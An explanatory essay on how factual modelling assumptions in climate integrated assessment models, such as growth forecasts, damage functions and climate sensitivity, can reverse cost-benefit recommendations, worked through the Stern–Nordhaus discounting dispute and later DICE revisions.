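# How empirical modelling assumptions can silently decide an AI's moral conclusions

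## How can a factual assumption settle a moral question?

A consequentialist decision system is a person, an institution or an AI that ranks options by the value of their predicted outcomes. Examples are a finance ministry that funds the projects with the largest predicted net benefit, and an AI adviser that compares two climate policies by how much good each would do. Any such system has a value function, which scores outcomes as better or worse, and a model of the world, which predicts the outcome of each option. Its moral conclusions depend on both, so changing a disputed number in the model can reverse the recommendation even if the value function stays the same.

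Climate economics has the longest public record of such reversals. For three decades, economists have built models that estimate the monetary cost of future warming, rerun them with one another's numbers and argued about the results. In the most famous dispute, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed over how much less a future loss should count than a present one.

### Values and a model of the world

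The system uses a model M to predict the outcome M(a) of each option a, and a value function V to score that outcome. It recommends the option with the highest V(M(a)). The economist Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, describes a social planner similarly: each policy leads to some state of society, a social welfare function scores that state, and the planner picks the policy with the highest score. V scores only predicted outcomes, so a contestable guess in M directly affects the ranking.

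In medicine this is obvious. Two doctors who both want only to keep a patient alive will prescribe differently if they disagree about what a drug does, and nobody would call that a moral disagreement. Climate policy is harder, because the question sounds moral all the way down: how much should people now give up for the sake of people a century from now? Yet the answer has the same structure. Take a moral premise, that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Add a factual premise, that people a century from now will be far richer than people today. Together they support a moral conclusion, that the present generation should pay less to spare its successors a given loss than it should if they were going to be poor. Anyone who rejects the factual premise can reject the conclusion and keep the moral premise. (This doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". The moral premise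 is there all along, and both sides may hold it.)

This disagreement starts as an ordinary factual one, but it leads to advice about what one generation should do for another. A reader who sees only the advice can't tell whether it came from values or forecasts.

Some moral views depend less on factual assumptions. The philosopher Mintz-Woo, in *The Ethics of Measuring Climate Change Impacts*, points out that deontological theories, which forbid certain acts whatever their consequences, can rule out an option before anyone predicts its results. A government that has already fixed a target, such as net zero emissions by 2050, also relies less on its model, because it has to find the cheapest way to meet the target but no longer has to estimate how bad warming would be. A system that decides everything by outcomes has no prohibitions or fixed targets to reduce its reliance on predictions.

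### How a climate model is put together

An integrated assessment model (IAM) joins the economy, the climate, climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions in order to compare policies. The most widely used is DICE, which Nordhaus first published in 1992. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, writes out the equations of the 2016 version, and they fall into four modules:

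- The socioeconomic module turns population, capital and productivity into output, and output into emissions. The modeller supplies the future paths of population and productivity from outside.
- The climate module turns emissions into carbon in the air and oceans, and that carbon into warming. A key input is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put its best estimate at 3°C in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.
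- The damages module consists of a damage function, the equation that turns a given warming into a loss of economic output. In this version of DICE, the share of output that survives warming of T degrees is 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), where π₁ and π₂ are numbers that the modeller has to estimate.
- The abatement-cost module gives the share of output that society must spend to cut its emissions by a given fraction. The share climbs steeply as the cuts get deeper.

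People consume or invest the output that remains after damage and abatement, and the investment adds to the next period's capital. The modules therefore form a loop in which more output leads to more emissions, more warming and more damage, which leaves less output.

DICE ranks paths of saving and emission cuts with a separate value function, which adds up the utility that everyone gets from consumption in every period and counts later utility for less. Mintz-Woo calls this total discounted utilitarianism. A computer then searches for the path with the highest total. When economists call that path "optimal", they mean optimal according to this one moral theory, given these four modules.

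The figure governments most often take from such models is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm done by emitting one more ton. One way to calculate it is to run the model with and without an extra ton emitted today, find the difference in consumption for each year, discount the later differences and add them all up. The Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, lists the steps as socioeconomic projections, climate, damages and discounting. Abatement cost isn't included because it isn't part of the harm a ton does. The ton may be of carbon or of carbon dioxide, and the difference matters because a ton of carbon makes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide.

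Changing only the value function can change this figure greatly. Mastrandrea's *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy* compares two sets of results from PAGE, an IAM built by the economist Chris Hope. Under PAGE's standard settings, the mean estimate was $12 per ton of carbon ($3.3 per ton of carbon dioxide). When Hope discounted future harm much less, it was $63 per ton of carbon ($17.2 per ton of carbon dioxide). Changing the empirical inputs can also change the figure greatly, and the formula for the discount rate is the simplest example.

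### The Ramsey rule

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits are marked down. Most climate economists set it with a formula that goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and δ is pure time preference, the part of r that gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much; if η is 1.5, it is worth about 35 percent as much. When consumption grows by g a year, the value of an extra pound therefore falls by about ηg a year, and adding δ gives r.

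Mintz-Woo gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5 percent for δ, 0.5 to 4 for η and 1 to 3 percent for g. The lowest values together give a discount rate of 0.5 percent, and the highest give 13.5 percent. Few people would defend either extreme, but the spread gives some idea of how much the rate can vary with the values chosen.

### Empirical, ethical and mixed assumptions

Growth, climate sensitivity and damages are empirical assumptions. Mintz-Woo's test is whether people could in principle observe the quantity without making a moral judgment. The words "in principle" matter because nobody has observed a modern economy at 4°C of warming, and governments have to decide before anyone does. Growth is the clearest case. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) call growth "entirely positive in nature", meaning purely factual,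 because with hindsight anyone can look up the true value.

Pure time preference is an ethical assumption. Economists can measure how impatient people are, and over short periods they find yearly discount rates that can reach 30 percent. But those experiments mostly concern small private sums over days or months. They don't establish how a government should weigh the welfare of people who are not yet born, and Freeman and Groom set them aside for that reason. Other ethical assumptions get less attention. Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues argue in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that the debate about discounting is too narrow, and that inequality, risk and population ethics matter equally. According to work that Mintz-Woo cites, the choice between maximising total and average welfare can change the social cost of carbon as much as the choice of discount rate does. Deciding whether harm to foreigners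 counts at all can also change it substantially.

Economists estimate the elasticity of marginal utility (η) from behaviour, but somebody also has to choose it on moral grounds. The British estimates that Freeman and Groom collect are 1.3 from surveys of life satisfaction, about 1.5 from how steeply income tax rises, 1.6 from saving, and 2.2 from purchases of insurance. A pooled estimate is 1.53. They nonetheless recommend 1.25, which they describe as "a deliberate social calibration", partly because private saving and insurance show how people treat their own risks, not how society should treat inequality. Mintz-Woo classifies η as an entirely moral assumption, on the ground that the trade-offs people make within their own lives give no guidance on trade-offs between different people. He is right that no measurement settles the value of η, but his position seems too strong, since evidence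 on how much an extra pound adds to someone's well-being must bear on the question somehow.

η often has more than one role. In some models it also sets how much a loss counts when it falls on a poor region. Raising η then gives more weight to poor people today, who are generally more vulnerable to climate change, and less weight to a richer future. Mastrandrea notes that either effect can be larger, depending on the model.

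Sorting assumptions into empirical, ethical and mixed is good enough to show what happens when people agree on every ethical and mixed assumption but differ on one empirical one. Some philosophers doubt, however, that facts and values can be separated this neatly.

### Two advisers

Suppose two advisers, human or AI, consider a measure that costs £60 million today and prevents £1,000 million of harm in a hundred years, both at today's prices. Both advisers set δ at 0.5 percent and η at 1.5. The first expects consumption per person to grow by 1 percent a year, so her discount rate is 0.5 + 1.5 × 1 = 2 percent. The second expects 2 percent growth, so his rate is 0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5 percent.

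With continuous discounting, the harm is worth 1,000 × e^(−100r) today, which is about 135 for the first adviser and about 30 for the second. The measure costs 60, so the first adviser recommends it and the second advises against it.

The first adviser forecasts that people in a century will be about 2.7 times as rich as people now. With η at 1.5, a loss of 1,000 to them matters as much as a loss of about 223 would to people today. The second adviser forecasts that they will be about 7.4 times as rich, so the same loss matters only as much as a loss of 50 would today. Pure time preference then reduces both figures by 39 percent, to 135 and 30. The advisers apply the same moral rule but get different results because they disagree about how rich the people harmed will be.

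The example is less contrived than it may look. Freeman and Groom treat 1 to 1.5 as the most likely range for η in Britain, recommend a δ of 0.5 percent, and put plausible growth at 1 to 1.75 percent. The Treasury had been using 2 percent. With δ and η as the advisers have them, growth alone gives:

| Expected growth | Discount rate | Harm of 1,000, valued today | Measure costing 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
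| 1% | 2% | 135 | passes |
| 1.5% | 2.75% | 64 | passes |
| 1.75% | 3.125% | 44 | fails |
| 2% | 3.5% | 30 | fails |

The recommendation changes when growth is about 1.54 percent a year, slightly above the 1.5 percent that Freeman and Groom recommend and well inside their plausible range. Growth is therefore a deciding assumption in this case, meaning that changing it within its defensible range changes which option is recommended. Whether an assumption is deciding depends on the particular decision. Both advisers would approve the measure if it cost 20 and refuse it if it cost 200, even though they would disagree about growth just as much.

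Advisers can also agree for different reasons. A third adviser who expects 2 percent growth but sets η at 1 gets a discount rate of 2.5 percent, values the harm at 82 and approves the measure. She reaches the same verdict as the first adviser, but with a different forecast and a different view of inequality. So one can't infer people's values from their recommendations, or assume that people who make the same recommendation share any values.

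### What "silently" means

An assumption decides a conclusion silently when the advice gives its reader no sign that the assumption did so. Nobody need have concealed anything.

Sometimes the assumption is unstated. The damage estimates behind the 2007 version of DICE treat the effects of warming on forestry, water systems, construction, fisheries and outdoor recreation as negligible. Mastrandrea observes that this amounts to assuming costless and unlimited adaptation in those sectors. A reader could study the damage function closely and still miss this assumption, because it consists in what the modellers left out.

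More often the assumption is stated but never shown to be decisive. The second adviser could accurately list "growth: 2 percent" in a table of inputs and give his verdict twenty pages later without connecting the two. Official practice can encourage this for respectable reasons. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to stop testing projects against alternative discount rates, because a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that span generations, they would have officials report the undiscounted benefits over time so that people can discuss fairness separately. But they also warn that long-term appraisals are "hypersensitive to the choice of the discount rate". An appraisal at one rate doesn't show whether another defensible rate would reverse its conclusion.

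The assumption can also enter as a technical default. Mintz-Woo remarks that money figures "can appear value-free". Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, holds that the economics of cost and benefit is in effect applied ethics, but adds that some economists believe their discipline is independent of ethics. Those economists have little reason to look for a moral conclusion in a discount rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gave British officials a rate of 3.5 percent for proposals lasting up to 30 years, made up of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for catastrophic risk and 2 percent for growth, with η at 1. The growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999. An official who discounted a flood barrier at 3.5 percent was therefore also forecasting the growth of British consumption, and could do so without realising it. The University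 of York (2026) reported that the government cut the rate to 3 percent in November 2026, the first significant change in a quarter of a century. At the new rate, a pound of benefit 30 years away is worth about 41 pence today instead of 36.

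## Did ethics or facts decide the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus?

In 2006 British officials discounted most public projects at 3.5 percent a year. That autumn Nicholas Stern, the head of the government's economists, published a study of climate change whose assumptions imply a rate of about 1.4 percent. Stern had been chief economist of the World Bank and second permanent secretary at the Treasury before the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, asked him in 2005 to review the economics of climate change (Ackerman 2007, *Debating Climate Economics*). The *Stern Review* called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Within weeks William Nordhaus replied that this conclusion depended on one extreme assumption about discounting.

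Most commentators took up that point, and the dispute became known as an ethical one about how much later generations count. That is partly right, since Nordhaus's own reruns of DICE show that discounting had a very large effect on the price of carbon. But the disagreement about discounting was partly about what market data can prove. Economists have also since reached policies close to Stern's while keeping a time preference as high as Nordhaus's, by changing the model's assumptions about the climate and the damage it does.

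### Two recommendations

Stern estimated that unabated climate change would be like losing at least 5 percent of world output every year, and perhaps 20 percent or more, while emissions could be cut for around 1 percent. According to Resilience's *The dangers* (2006), he put the harm from each ton of carbon dioxide at $85 or more, and the cost of avoiding it at less than $25.

Nordhaus (2006) explains in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that the 5 percent works like an annuity. It is the steady loss, starting today, that would be as bad as the projected losses, which start near zero and grow. In one of the Review's high-damage scenarios, the average loss is below 1 percent of output in 2050, 2.9 percent in 2100 and 13.8 percent in 2200. The equivalent steady loss is 14.4 percent, higher than even the loss in 2200, mainly because the calculation gives so much weight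 to the centuries after that.

Nordhaus agreed with Stern about the direction of policy. He called the Review's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size", supported a worldwide price on carbon, and complained that the Bush administration had rejected binding limits without any economic analysis. He recommended a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and much deeper ones later in the century. A society can invest for its successors in many ways, and he argued that for now the best returns come mostly from equipment, education and research, including research into low-carbon technology. As countries grow richer, it becomes efficient to invest more in cutting emissions.

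So both men wanted to tax carbon, and they disagreed about how much and how soon.

### Three runs of DICE

Stern had used Chris Hope's model, PAGE. Nordhaus thought it virtually impossible for outsiders to examine that analysis in detail, so he put Stern's assumption about time preference into DICE and looked at how the carbon price changed. In these runs, the carbon price is also the social cost of carbon along the best path.

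| | δ | η | Price in 2005, per ton of carbon | Same price per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: standard DICE | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17.12 | about $5 |
| Run 2: Stern's time preference | 0.1% | 1 | $159 | about $43 |
| Run 3: the same, with η recalibrated | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 | about $5 |
| Stern's own figure, from PAGE | 0.1% | 1 | $311 | $85 |

In the first run, the best policy cuts emissions by 6 percent in 2005, 14 percent in 2050 and 25 percent in 2100. In the second, the cuts already reach 50 percent in 2015 and rise less steeply over time. Nordhaus changed only δ between the runs, so within DICE that one number accounts for both the change in policy and the whole ninefold rise in the carbon price.

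But it reaches only $159, about half of Stern's figure. Nordhaus says in a footnote that he could not identify the reasons for the gap because the two models differ. He adds that results become extremely sensitive to other inputs when the discount rate is close to zero.

The size of this leftover depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in dollars. As a ratio, time preference explains most of the gap. Stern's price is about 18 times Nordhaus's, and the change in δ supplies a factor of 9, which leaves a factor of 2. In dollars, time preference explains slightly less than half, because the change in δ adds $142 and another $152 remains. Both measures are valid, but a reader who sees only one will get a different idea of what the dispute was about than a reader who sees only the other.

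Critics at the time offered several explanations for the rest. Nordhaus thought the Review's damage estimates were far higher than usual, and suspected that this was due to high climate sensitivity, added catastrophes and health effects, and a selective reading of the literature. He also listed an adjustment for inequality between countries, which is an ethical choice. Tol and Yohe (2006) blamed the low discount rate too, but also accused the Review of counting risk twice and of assuming that societies would remain equally vulnerable to climate change for two centuries or more. They called the low discount rate debatable, but attributed the other two problems to substandard analysis.

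The third run keeps Stern's near-equal treatment of the generations and still gives almost the same carbon price as standard DICE. A near-zero time preference leads to Stern's policy when combined with a low η, but not by itself.

The reason is that a higher η gives less weight to losses that fall on richer people. At 2.25, an extra dollar is worth only about a fifth as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Someone who gives every generation equal weight but cares strongly about inequality can therefore end up with Nordhaus's policy. Nordhaus is accordingly more careful in the abstract of *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) than in that of the 2006 version. He attributes Stern's conclusions to a near-zero time discount rate "combined with a specific utility function".

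Raising η weakens the case for early cuts only if later generations are richer. The Review expected consumption per person to grow by 1.3 percent a year, from $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200. Climate damage of 13.8 percent would reduce the later figure to $81,000. Nordhaus found it hardly compelling to ask people on $7,600 to make sacrifices for people on $81,000. If growth were zero, ηg would be zero whatever the value of η, and the second and third runs would have almost the same discount rate. The large gap between $159 and $19.55 therefore depends on a growth forecast that got little attention because both sides accepted it.

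### What market returns can settle

Nordhaus chose 2.25 so that DICE would reproduce the saving and the returns on capital that economists observe, not because he thought it was the morally right degree of concern about inequality. Under the Ramsey rule, if the return is 5 percent and growth is 2 percent, η has to be 2.5 when δ is zero, and δ has to be 3 percent when η is 1. (DICE's numbers are slightly different because its population grows and its growth is uneven.) Market data therefore determine which combinations of δ and η are possible, but not the value of either one.

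Stern's pair of values does not fit the data. In the second run, the world's net saving rate almost doubles, and consumption has to fall by about 14 percent, or $6 trillion a year. People do not save this much, and Nordhaus doubted that they should, given how fast average consumption was growing. He also objected that near-zero discounting makes present decisions depend on guesses about what will happen centuries from now.

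Stern holds that market interest rates cannot settle what the living owe to later generations. *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy* (Espagne, Perrissin Fabert and colleagues, 2012) describes his view that the only good reason to give later welfare less weight is that humanity might die out first. On that reading, a δ of 0.1 percent implies a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, and a δ of 1.5 percent implies a 22 percent chance. In *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk*, Dietz and Stern (2014) call any discounting above the extinction risk "discrimination by date of birth". At 2 percent, a life that starts 35 years later counts half as much as an identical one that starts now. An interest rate can't justify this discounting, because people not yet born neither lend nor borrow.

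This seems right about δ, but it doesn't settle the discount rate, because it leaves η open. It also doesn't answer the point about investment. If a dollar put into research or equipment would leave later generations better off than a dollar spent on cutting emissions, someone who cares about those generations has a reason to prefer the investment. How large those returns are is a factual question, and so is whether anyone will actually make the investment and pass on the proceeds. Nordhaus also listed other ethical views that don't lead to Stern's formula. One is that each generation should leave at least as much capital as it inherited. Another is that we should do the most for the poorest generation, which is the present one if growth continues.

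Nordhaus considered the proposal that governments use the low rate for climate policy and market rates for everything else. He called it a roundabout way of deciding to slow climate change sharply, and argued that if that is the aim, adopting a limit on warming directly would be more efficient and more transparent. This is a good objection to hiding a moral decision in a technical input, and it applies to high rates as much as to low ones.

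Market data don't yield one obvious interest rate either. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis, but he thought economists were much less certain than they believed about which interest rate to use for climate change. The dispute over discounting was therefore ethical where it concerned δ and factual where it concerned returns and growth. Where it concerned η, it was about the relevance of facts to values.

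### Different facts, same time preference

Espagne and colleagues compared Stern's and Nordhaus's inputs one by one. By then Nordhaus had moved to a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which with growth of 1.3 percent gives a discount rate of 4.1 percent. Both men assumed the same growth, and their ordinary damage functions were close, although Stern's additional estimates, which included non-market harm, were about twice as high. Two factual differences remained.

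The first is climate sensitivity, which is 3°C in DICE. In the Stern scenario they examined, it ranges from 2.4 to 5.4°C, which they represented by 4°C. The second is the future cost of cutting emissions. Nordhaus assumed that the technology that could eliminate the last emissions would cost $1,200 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2005 and still cost $950 in 2100. Stern expected the average cost of cuts to fall from $61 per ton in 2015 to $22 in 2050, even though the cuts would be ten times as deep by then.

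They put both sets of beliefs into a third model, RESPONSE, and ran all eight combinations. Four of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Assumptions | Social cost per ton of carbon dioxide, 2010 to 2130 | Emission cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All Nordhaus's | $5 rising to $14.50 | 16% in 2010, 25.5% in 2130 |
| Nordhaus's, with Stern's time preference | $36 rising to $95 | barely half by 2130 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's time preference | $7 rising to $20 | start in 2050, complete in 2090 |
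| All Stern's | $45 rising to $103 | complete by 2070 |

The carbon price depends mostly on time preference, but whether the economy stops emitting depends mostly on beliefs about technology. With slow technical progress, emissions cuts never exceed 55 percent by 2130, however the future is discounted. With fast progress, they always reach 100 percent by 2100. A government setting a carbon price and one setting a date for zero emissions could therefore reach different answers about what divides Stern from Nordhaus.

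Two features of the set-up complicate the table's comparison. RESPONSE fixes η at 1, so the modellers had to raise Nordhaus's δ to 2.8 percent to reproduce his 4.1 percent. What they call time preference therefore includes the disagreement about η. Their version of Nordhaus also recommends only about half as much as he did, which exaggerates the gap between him and Stern.

Espagne and colleagues then ran every combination of five values for each of six inputs, 15,625 scenarios in all, and fitted a linear regression to the results. They report elasticities, the percentage change in the result when an input rises by 1 percent. For the social cost of carbon, the elasticity is about 1 for climate sensitivity, −0.7 for time preference and only −0.07 for technical progress. For emission cuts, technology and climate sensitivity each affect the result more than time preference does from 2050 on.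 They conclude that beliefs about growth, technology, damages and climate sensitivity matter as much as beliefs about time preference.

That conclusion holds for the path of emissions, but for the social cost of carbon it seems too strong as an account of the dispute. An elasticity compares equal percentage changes, but Stern and Nordhaus differed by only a third on climate sensitivity (3°C against 4°C) and, as RESPONSE represents it, by a factor of 28 on time preference. Replacing Nordhaus's time preference with Stern's raises Nordhaus's 2010 price about sevenfold, while replacing his climate sensitivity with Stern's raises it only slightly.

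(Growth, incidentally, raises the social cost of carbon in these scenarios, whereas in the example of the two advisers it lowered the value of preventing harm. There the harm was a fixed sum. Here it is a share of output, so a richer world has more to lose, and with η at 1 this offsets the heavier discounting.)

Dietz and Stern asked whether different facts alone could justify strong emissions controls. They took the 2010 version of DICE, kept δ at 1.5 percent and η at 1.5 despite their ethical misgivings, and changed three of the model's empirical assumptions.

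In standard DICE, warming lowers output in the year it occurs, but productivity keeps improving regardless. Even if nobody controls emissions, the model projects consumption per person in 2205 at more than 15 times its 2005 level. Dietz and Stern let part of the damage fall on the capital stock or on productivity, so that damage in one year leaves the economy permanently weaker. This is a structural assumption, a choice about the form of the model rather than the value of one number.

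They also made damage rise faster at high temperatures. The standard function implies that 4°C of warming reduces output by about 4 percent and that about 18°C would halve it. They tried a function proposed by Martin Weitzman, in which output halves at 6°C, and a steeper one, in which it halves at 4°C.

Finally, they allowed for a high climate sensitivity. Standard DICE gives a best carbon price for 2015 of $44 per ton of carbon, in 2005 dollars.

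| | Damage to capital | Damage to productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard damage function | $76 | $118 |
| Output halves at 6°C | $91 | $133 |
| Output halves at 4°C | $178 | $233 |
| Output halves at 6°C, climate sensitivity 6°C | $196 | $271 |

The top row is the most striking because it uses the ordinary damage function. Dietz and Stern only moved part of the damage from this year's output to the sources of later output, and the price rose by 70 to 170 percent. The bottom right-hand figure is six times the standard one, not far short of the ninefold rise Nordhaus got from changing δ.

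In their main results, they replaced the single value of climate sensitivity with a probability distribution. With the steeper damage functions, this gives a 2015 price of $32 to $103 per ton of carbon dioxide, in 2012 dollars, and holds expected warming to about 1.5 to 2°C. With the ordinary damage function, the price is slightly lower with the distribution than with a fixed sensitivity of 3°C. Climate risk therefore raises the price only when damage is steep enough to make the hot outcomes disastrous.

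None of this establishes that the harsher assumptions are true, and Dietz and Stern call the work a preliminary investigation. They also warn that DICE leaves out the cost of adjusting quickly, so the highest starting prices need caution. What they did establish is that a person can hold to a high time preference and still have reason to want deep cuts. (Lower discounting would strengthen the case further, as Stern's team had found in its own tests with PAGE.)

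### Why the order of the steps matters

*Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, a 2020 study by Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, comes closest to showing how much facts and ethics each contribute to the case for strong controls. They began with the 2016 version of DICE, in which the best policy lets the world warm by 3.5°C by 2100, and updated it in stages. At first they kept Nordhaus's discounting, with δ at 1.5 percent and η at 1.45.

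They started with the climate module. Its carbon cycle approximation suited emissions far higher than the Paris Agreement allows, so it overstated how much each ton would add to atmospheric carbon dioxide if total emissions stayed low. They replaced it and recalibrated the heat equations to match more advanced climate models. These changes lowered the model's optimal warming for 2100 by half a degree, to just under 3°C.

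The next change was to the damage function. The old one put the loss from 3°C of warming at 2.1 percent of world output. The new one, from a later survey of the literature that corrected for studies that weren't independent of one another, put it at 6.7 percent. This lowered the optimal warming to 2.2°C. The changes so far had closed most of the gap between Nordhaus's policy and the 2°C target without altering any moral assumption.

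Only then did they change the discounting. They used a survey of 173 experts, whose median answers were 0.5 percent for δ and 1 for η. The best temperature fell again, to 1.7°C. (They also ran the model for each expert separately and took the median result, which came to 2.0°C.)

One might conclude that facts took off 1.3°C and ethics 0.5°C. But Hänsel and colleagues also changed the discounting in the original model, before any other update, and there the same median answers took off 1.1°C. Set out together, the figures look like this:

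| Best warming in 2100 | Nordhaus's discounting | Median expert's discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Original DICE | 3.5°C | 2.4°C |
| New climate module and damages | 2.2°C | 1.7°C |

The total fall from top left to bottom right is 1.8°C. If the facts change first (down, then across), they account for 1.3°C of it and discounting for 0.5°C. If discounting changes first (across, then down), it accounts for 1.1°C and the facts for 0.7°C. Whichever change comes first contributes more, presumably because each further tenth of a degree is harder to avoid than the last.

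The same warning applies to Nordhaus's three runs. He changed time preference first and treated the rest of the difference as a residual. If he had started with Stern's climate and damage assumptions and changed time preference afterwards, the split might have been different. More careful modelling can't fix this, because when two assumptions interact, part of the effect comes from their combination and can't be assigned to either one alone.

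Nevertheless, Hänsel and colleagues conclude that discounting had the largest effect of all their updates. This is persuasive for the carbon price. With Nordhaus's discounting, the 2020 price rises from $39 per ton of carbon dioxide in the original model to $82 in the updated one, which also includes changes to other greenhouse gases, carbon removal technologies and how fast emissions can feasibly be cut. The median expert's discounting then raises the price to $208. So discounting multiplies the price by about 2.5 even when it is changed last, and all the other changes together multiply it by about 2.1. The conclusion is less secure for temperature, because a new damage function lowers the temperature by 0.8°C in their sequence and the new discounting, applied afterwards, lowers it by only 0.5°C.

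Temperature is also an imperfect measure of how strict a policy is. The new climate module lowers the best temperature, but it also lowers the social cost of carbon and delays the date by which emissions should reach zero, because a given effort leads to less warming than Nordhaus had thought. Whether a factual correction raises or lowers the best temperature can even depend on the values that go with it. The new carbon cycle, one part of the correction, lowers it with Nordhaus's discounting and raises it with the median expert's.

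With every update in place, the best policy leads to 2.0°C of warming in 2100 under Nordhaus's discounting and 1.4°C under the median expert's. About three-quarters of the experts' views on discounting lead to a policy that keeps warming below 2°C, and about a third lead to one that keeps it below 1.5°C.

### What DICE-2023 changed

Nordhaus has since moved in the same direction. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, present DICE-2023, which has a carbon cycle from the same family as the one Hänsel and colleagues used. In the model, damage at 3°C of warming is 3.1 percent of output, almost double the earlier estimate. Of those 3.1 points, 1.6 come from published studies, 1 comes from research on tipping points, and 0.5 is a judgment about what the studies leave out. The best policy in the model now limits warming in 2100 to 2.6°C. The social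 cost of carbon under that policy is $50 per ton of carbon dioxide for 2020.

An earlier draft leaves to later research the question of how much each revision contributed. But in the new model, either of two further changes is enough for the 2°C target to pass the cost-benefit test. One is to discounting, a constant discount rate of 2 percent. The other is factual, damage about three times as high, at 9 percent of output for 3°C. Barrage and Nordhaus take the 9 percent figure from the same survey authors as Hänsel and colleagues, and describe it as a reasonable middle ground of those authors' preferred estimates.

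They also find that current models give largely similar estimates of the social cost of carbon when they use the same discount rate. At 2 percent, DICE-2023 gives $176 per ton of carbon dioxide. Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, got $185 from a separate model at the same near-term rate. This is good evidence that discounting explains much of the spread among recent estimates, but weaker evidence that the models make similar factual assumptions, since different damage and climate assumptions can offset one another in the total.

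The treatment of discounting has also changed, and not for moral reasons. In the 2023 draft of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus cut δ from 1.5 to 1 percent and raised η slightly because market interest rates had fallen. The cut in δ raises the weight on welfare a century from now from about 23 percent to about 37 percent of the weight on welfare today. Stern would object that we shouldn't care more about people in the next century because interest rates fell, but Nordhaus's method does treat the fall as a reason to change the number that represents how much they count.

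The published version instead adds half of a 5 percent risk premium to a risk-free return of 2 percent, giving a near-term rate of 4.5 percent. The half is an estimate of how closely the payoff from cutting emissions rises and falls with the economy as a whole. If the two were unrelated, no premium would be added and the near-term rate would be 2 percent, the rate at which the 2°C target passes. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for this estimate is thin.

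## How firm are the estimates that the models rest on?

Hänsel and colleagues replaced the damage function in DICE, which raised the estimated loss at 3°C of warming from 2.1 to 6.7 percent of world output. Both figures came from economists who had surveyed the published estimates. Some later estimates are higher still, and one of the most influential turned out to depend on five years of faulty data from Uzbekistan.

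### How economists estimate the damage

Nobody has observed the world economy at 3°C of warming, so every estimate of the damage is an extrapolation. The oldest method is to estimate the harm to each sector of the economy and add up the results. Nordhaus did this for the United States in 1991. He judged that 87 percent of output came from sectors that climate change would hardly affect, such as manufacturing, trade and finance, and estimated a loss of about a quarter of a percent of national income. He raised this to about 1 percent to cover what he had not measured, called the adjustment "purely ad hoc", and gave 2 percent as his hunch about the upper limit.

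Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, report that 11 of the 18 studies behind a 2014 summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used this method. They object that floods and fires damage factories as well as fields, and that a factory needs power and raw materials even if it operates indoors. This is a good objection, because the 87 percent figure assumes roughly zero damage to most of the economy without checking for any.

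Some estimates come from surveys. Nordhaus asked 19 people, including himself, how large the loss would be from 3°C of warming by 2090. Their answers ranged from nothing to 21 percent, with a median of 1.9 percent and a mean of 3.6 percent. For 6°C by the same date, they ranged from 0.8 to 62 percent. Keen and colleagues point out that eight of the ten economists in the group worked mainly outside environmental economics, and that one of its few climate scientists refused to give a number. A later survey included only economists who had published on climate in leading journals. Their average estimate was a loss of roughly 10 percent at 3°C, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*.

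Statistical studies use data on past weather and economic output. The early ones compared warm places with cold ones, which is risky because places trade with each other and differ in much besides temperature. Alaska and Maryland, for example, have similar incomes per person despite their different climates, but both rely on some grain grown elsewhere. Newer studies follow the same countries over many years and compare each country's growth in unusually hot years with its growth in other years. This removes the fixed differences between countries, but it measures the effect of a hot year rather than a hot climate. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) identifies the key assumption in one widely used projection method, which is that a lasting change in climate has the same long-run effect as a passing change in weather. This assumption could overstate the damage,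 since people adapt to heat they expect, or understate it, since a reservoir that lasts through one dry summer may not last through ten.

Economists can also start from models of physical impacts and work out what those impacts cost. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta, 2023) does this for a wide but incomplete set of impacts and estimates a loss of 10 to 12 percent of output by 2100 at 3°C of warming.

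### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines divergent estimates like these by treating each published estimate as a data point and fitting a curve through them all. However, *Between Two Worlds* (2022) examines two meta-analyses of climate damage that have vastly different implications for policy. One is by Nordhaus and Moffat, and the other, by Howard and Sterner, is the source of the 6.7 percent figure. Nordhaus used both in his Nobel Prize paper to show how uncertain the damage is.

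The estimates are not independent. Of the 13 studies in a regression that Nordhaus ran in 2013, five were his own earlier work and four came from the two other leading modellers. An estimate doesn't become better supported when its author updates and republishes it. The studies also measure different things, because some include catastrophes or slower growth and others don't.

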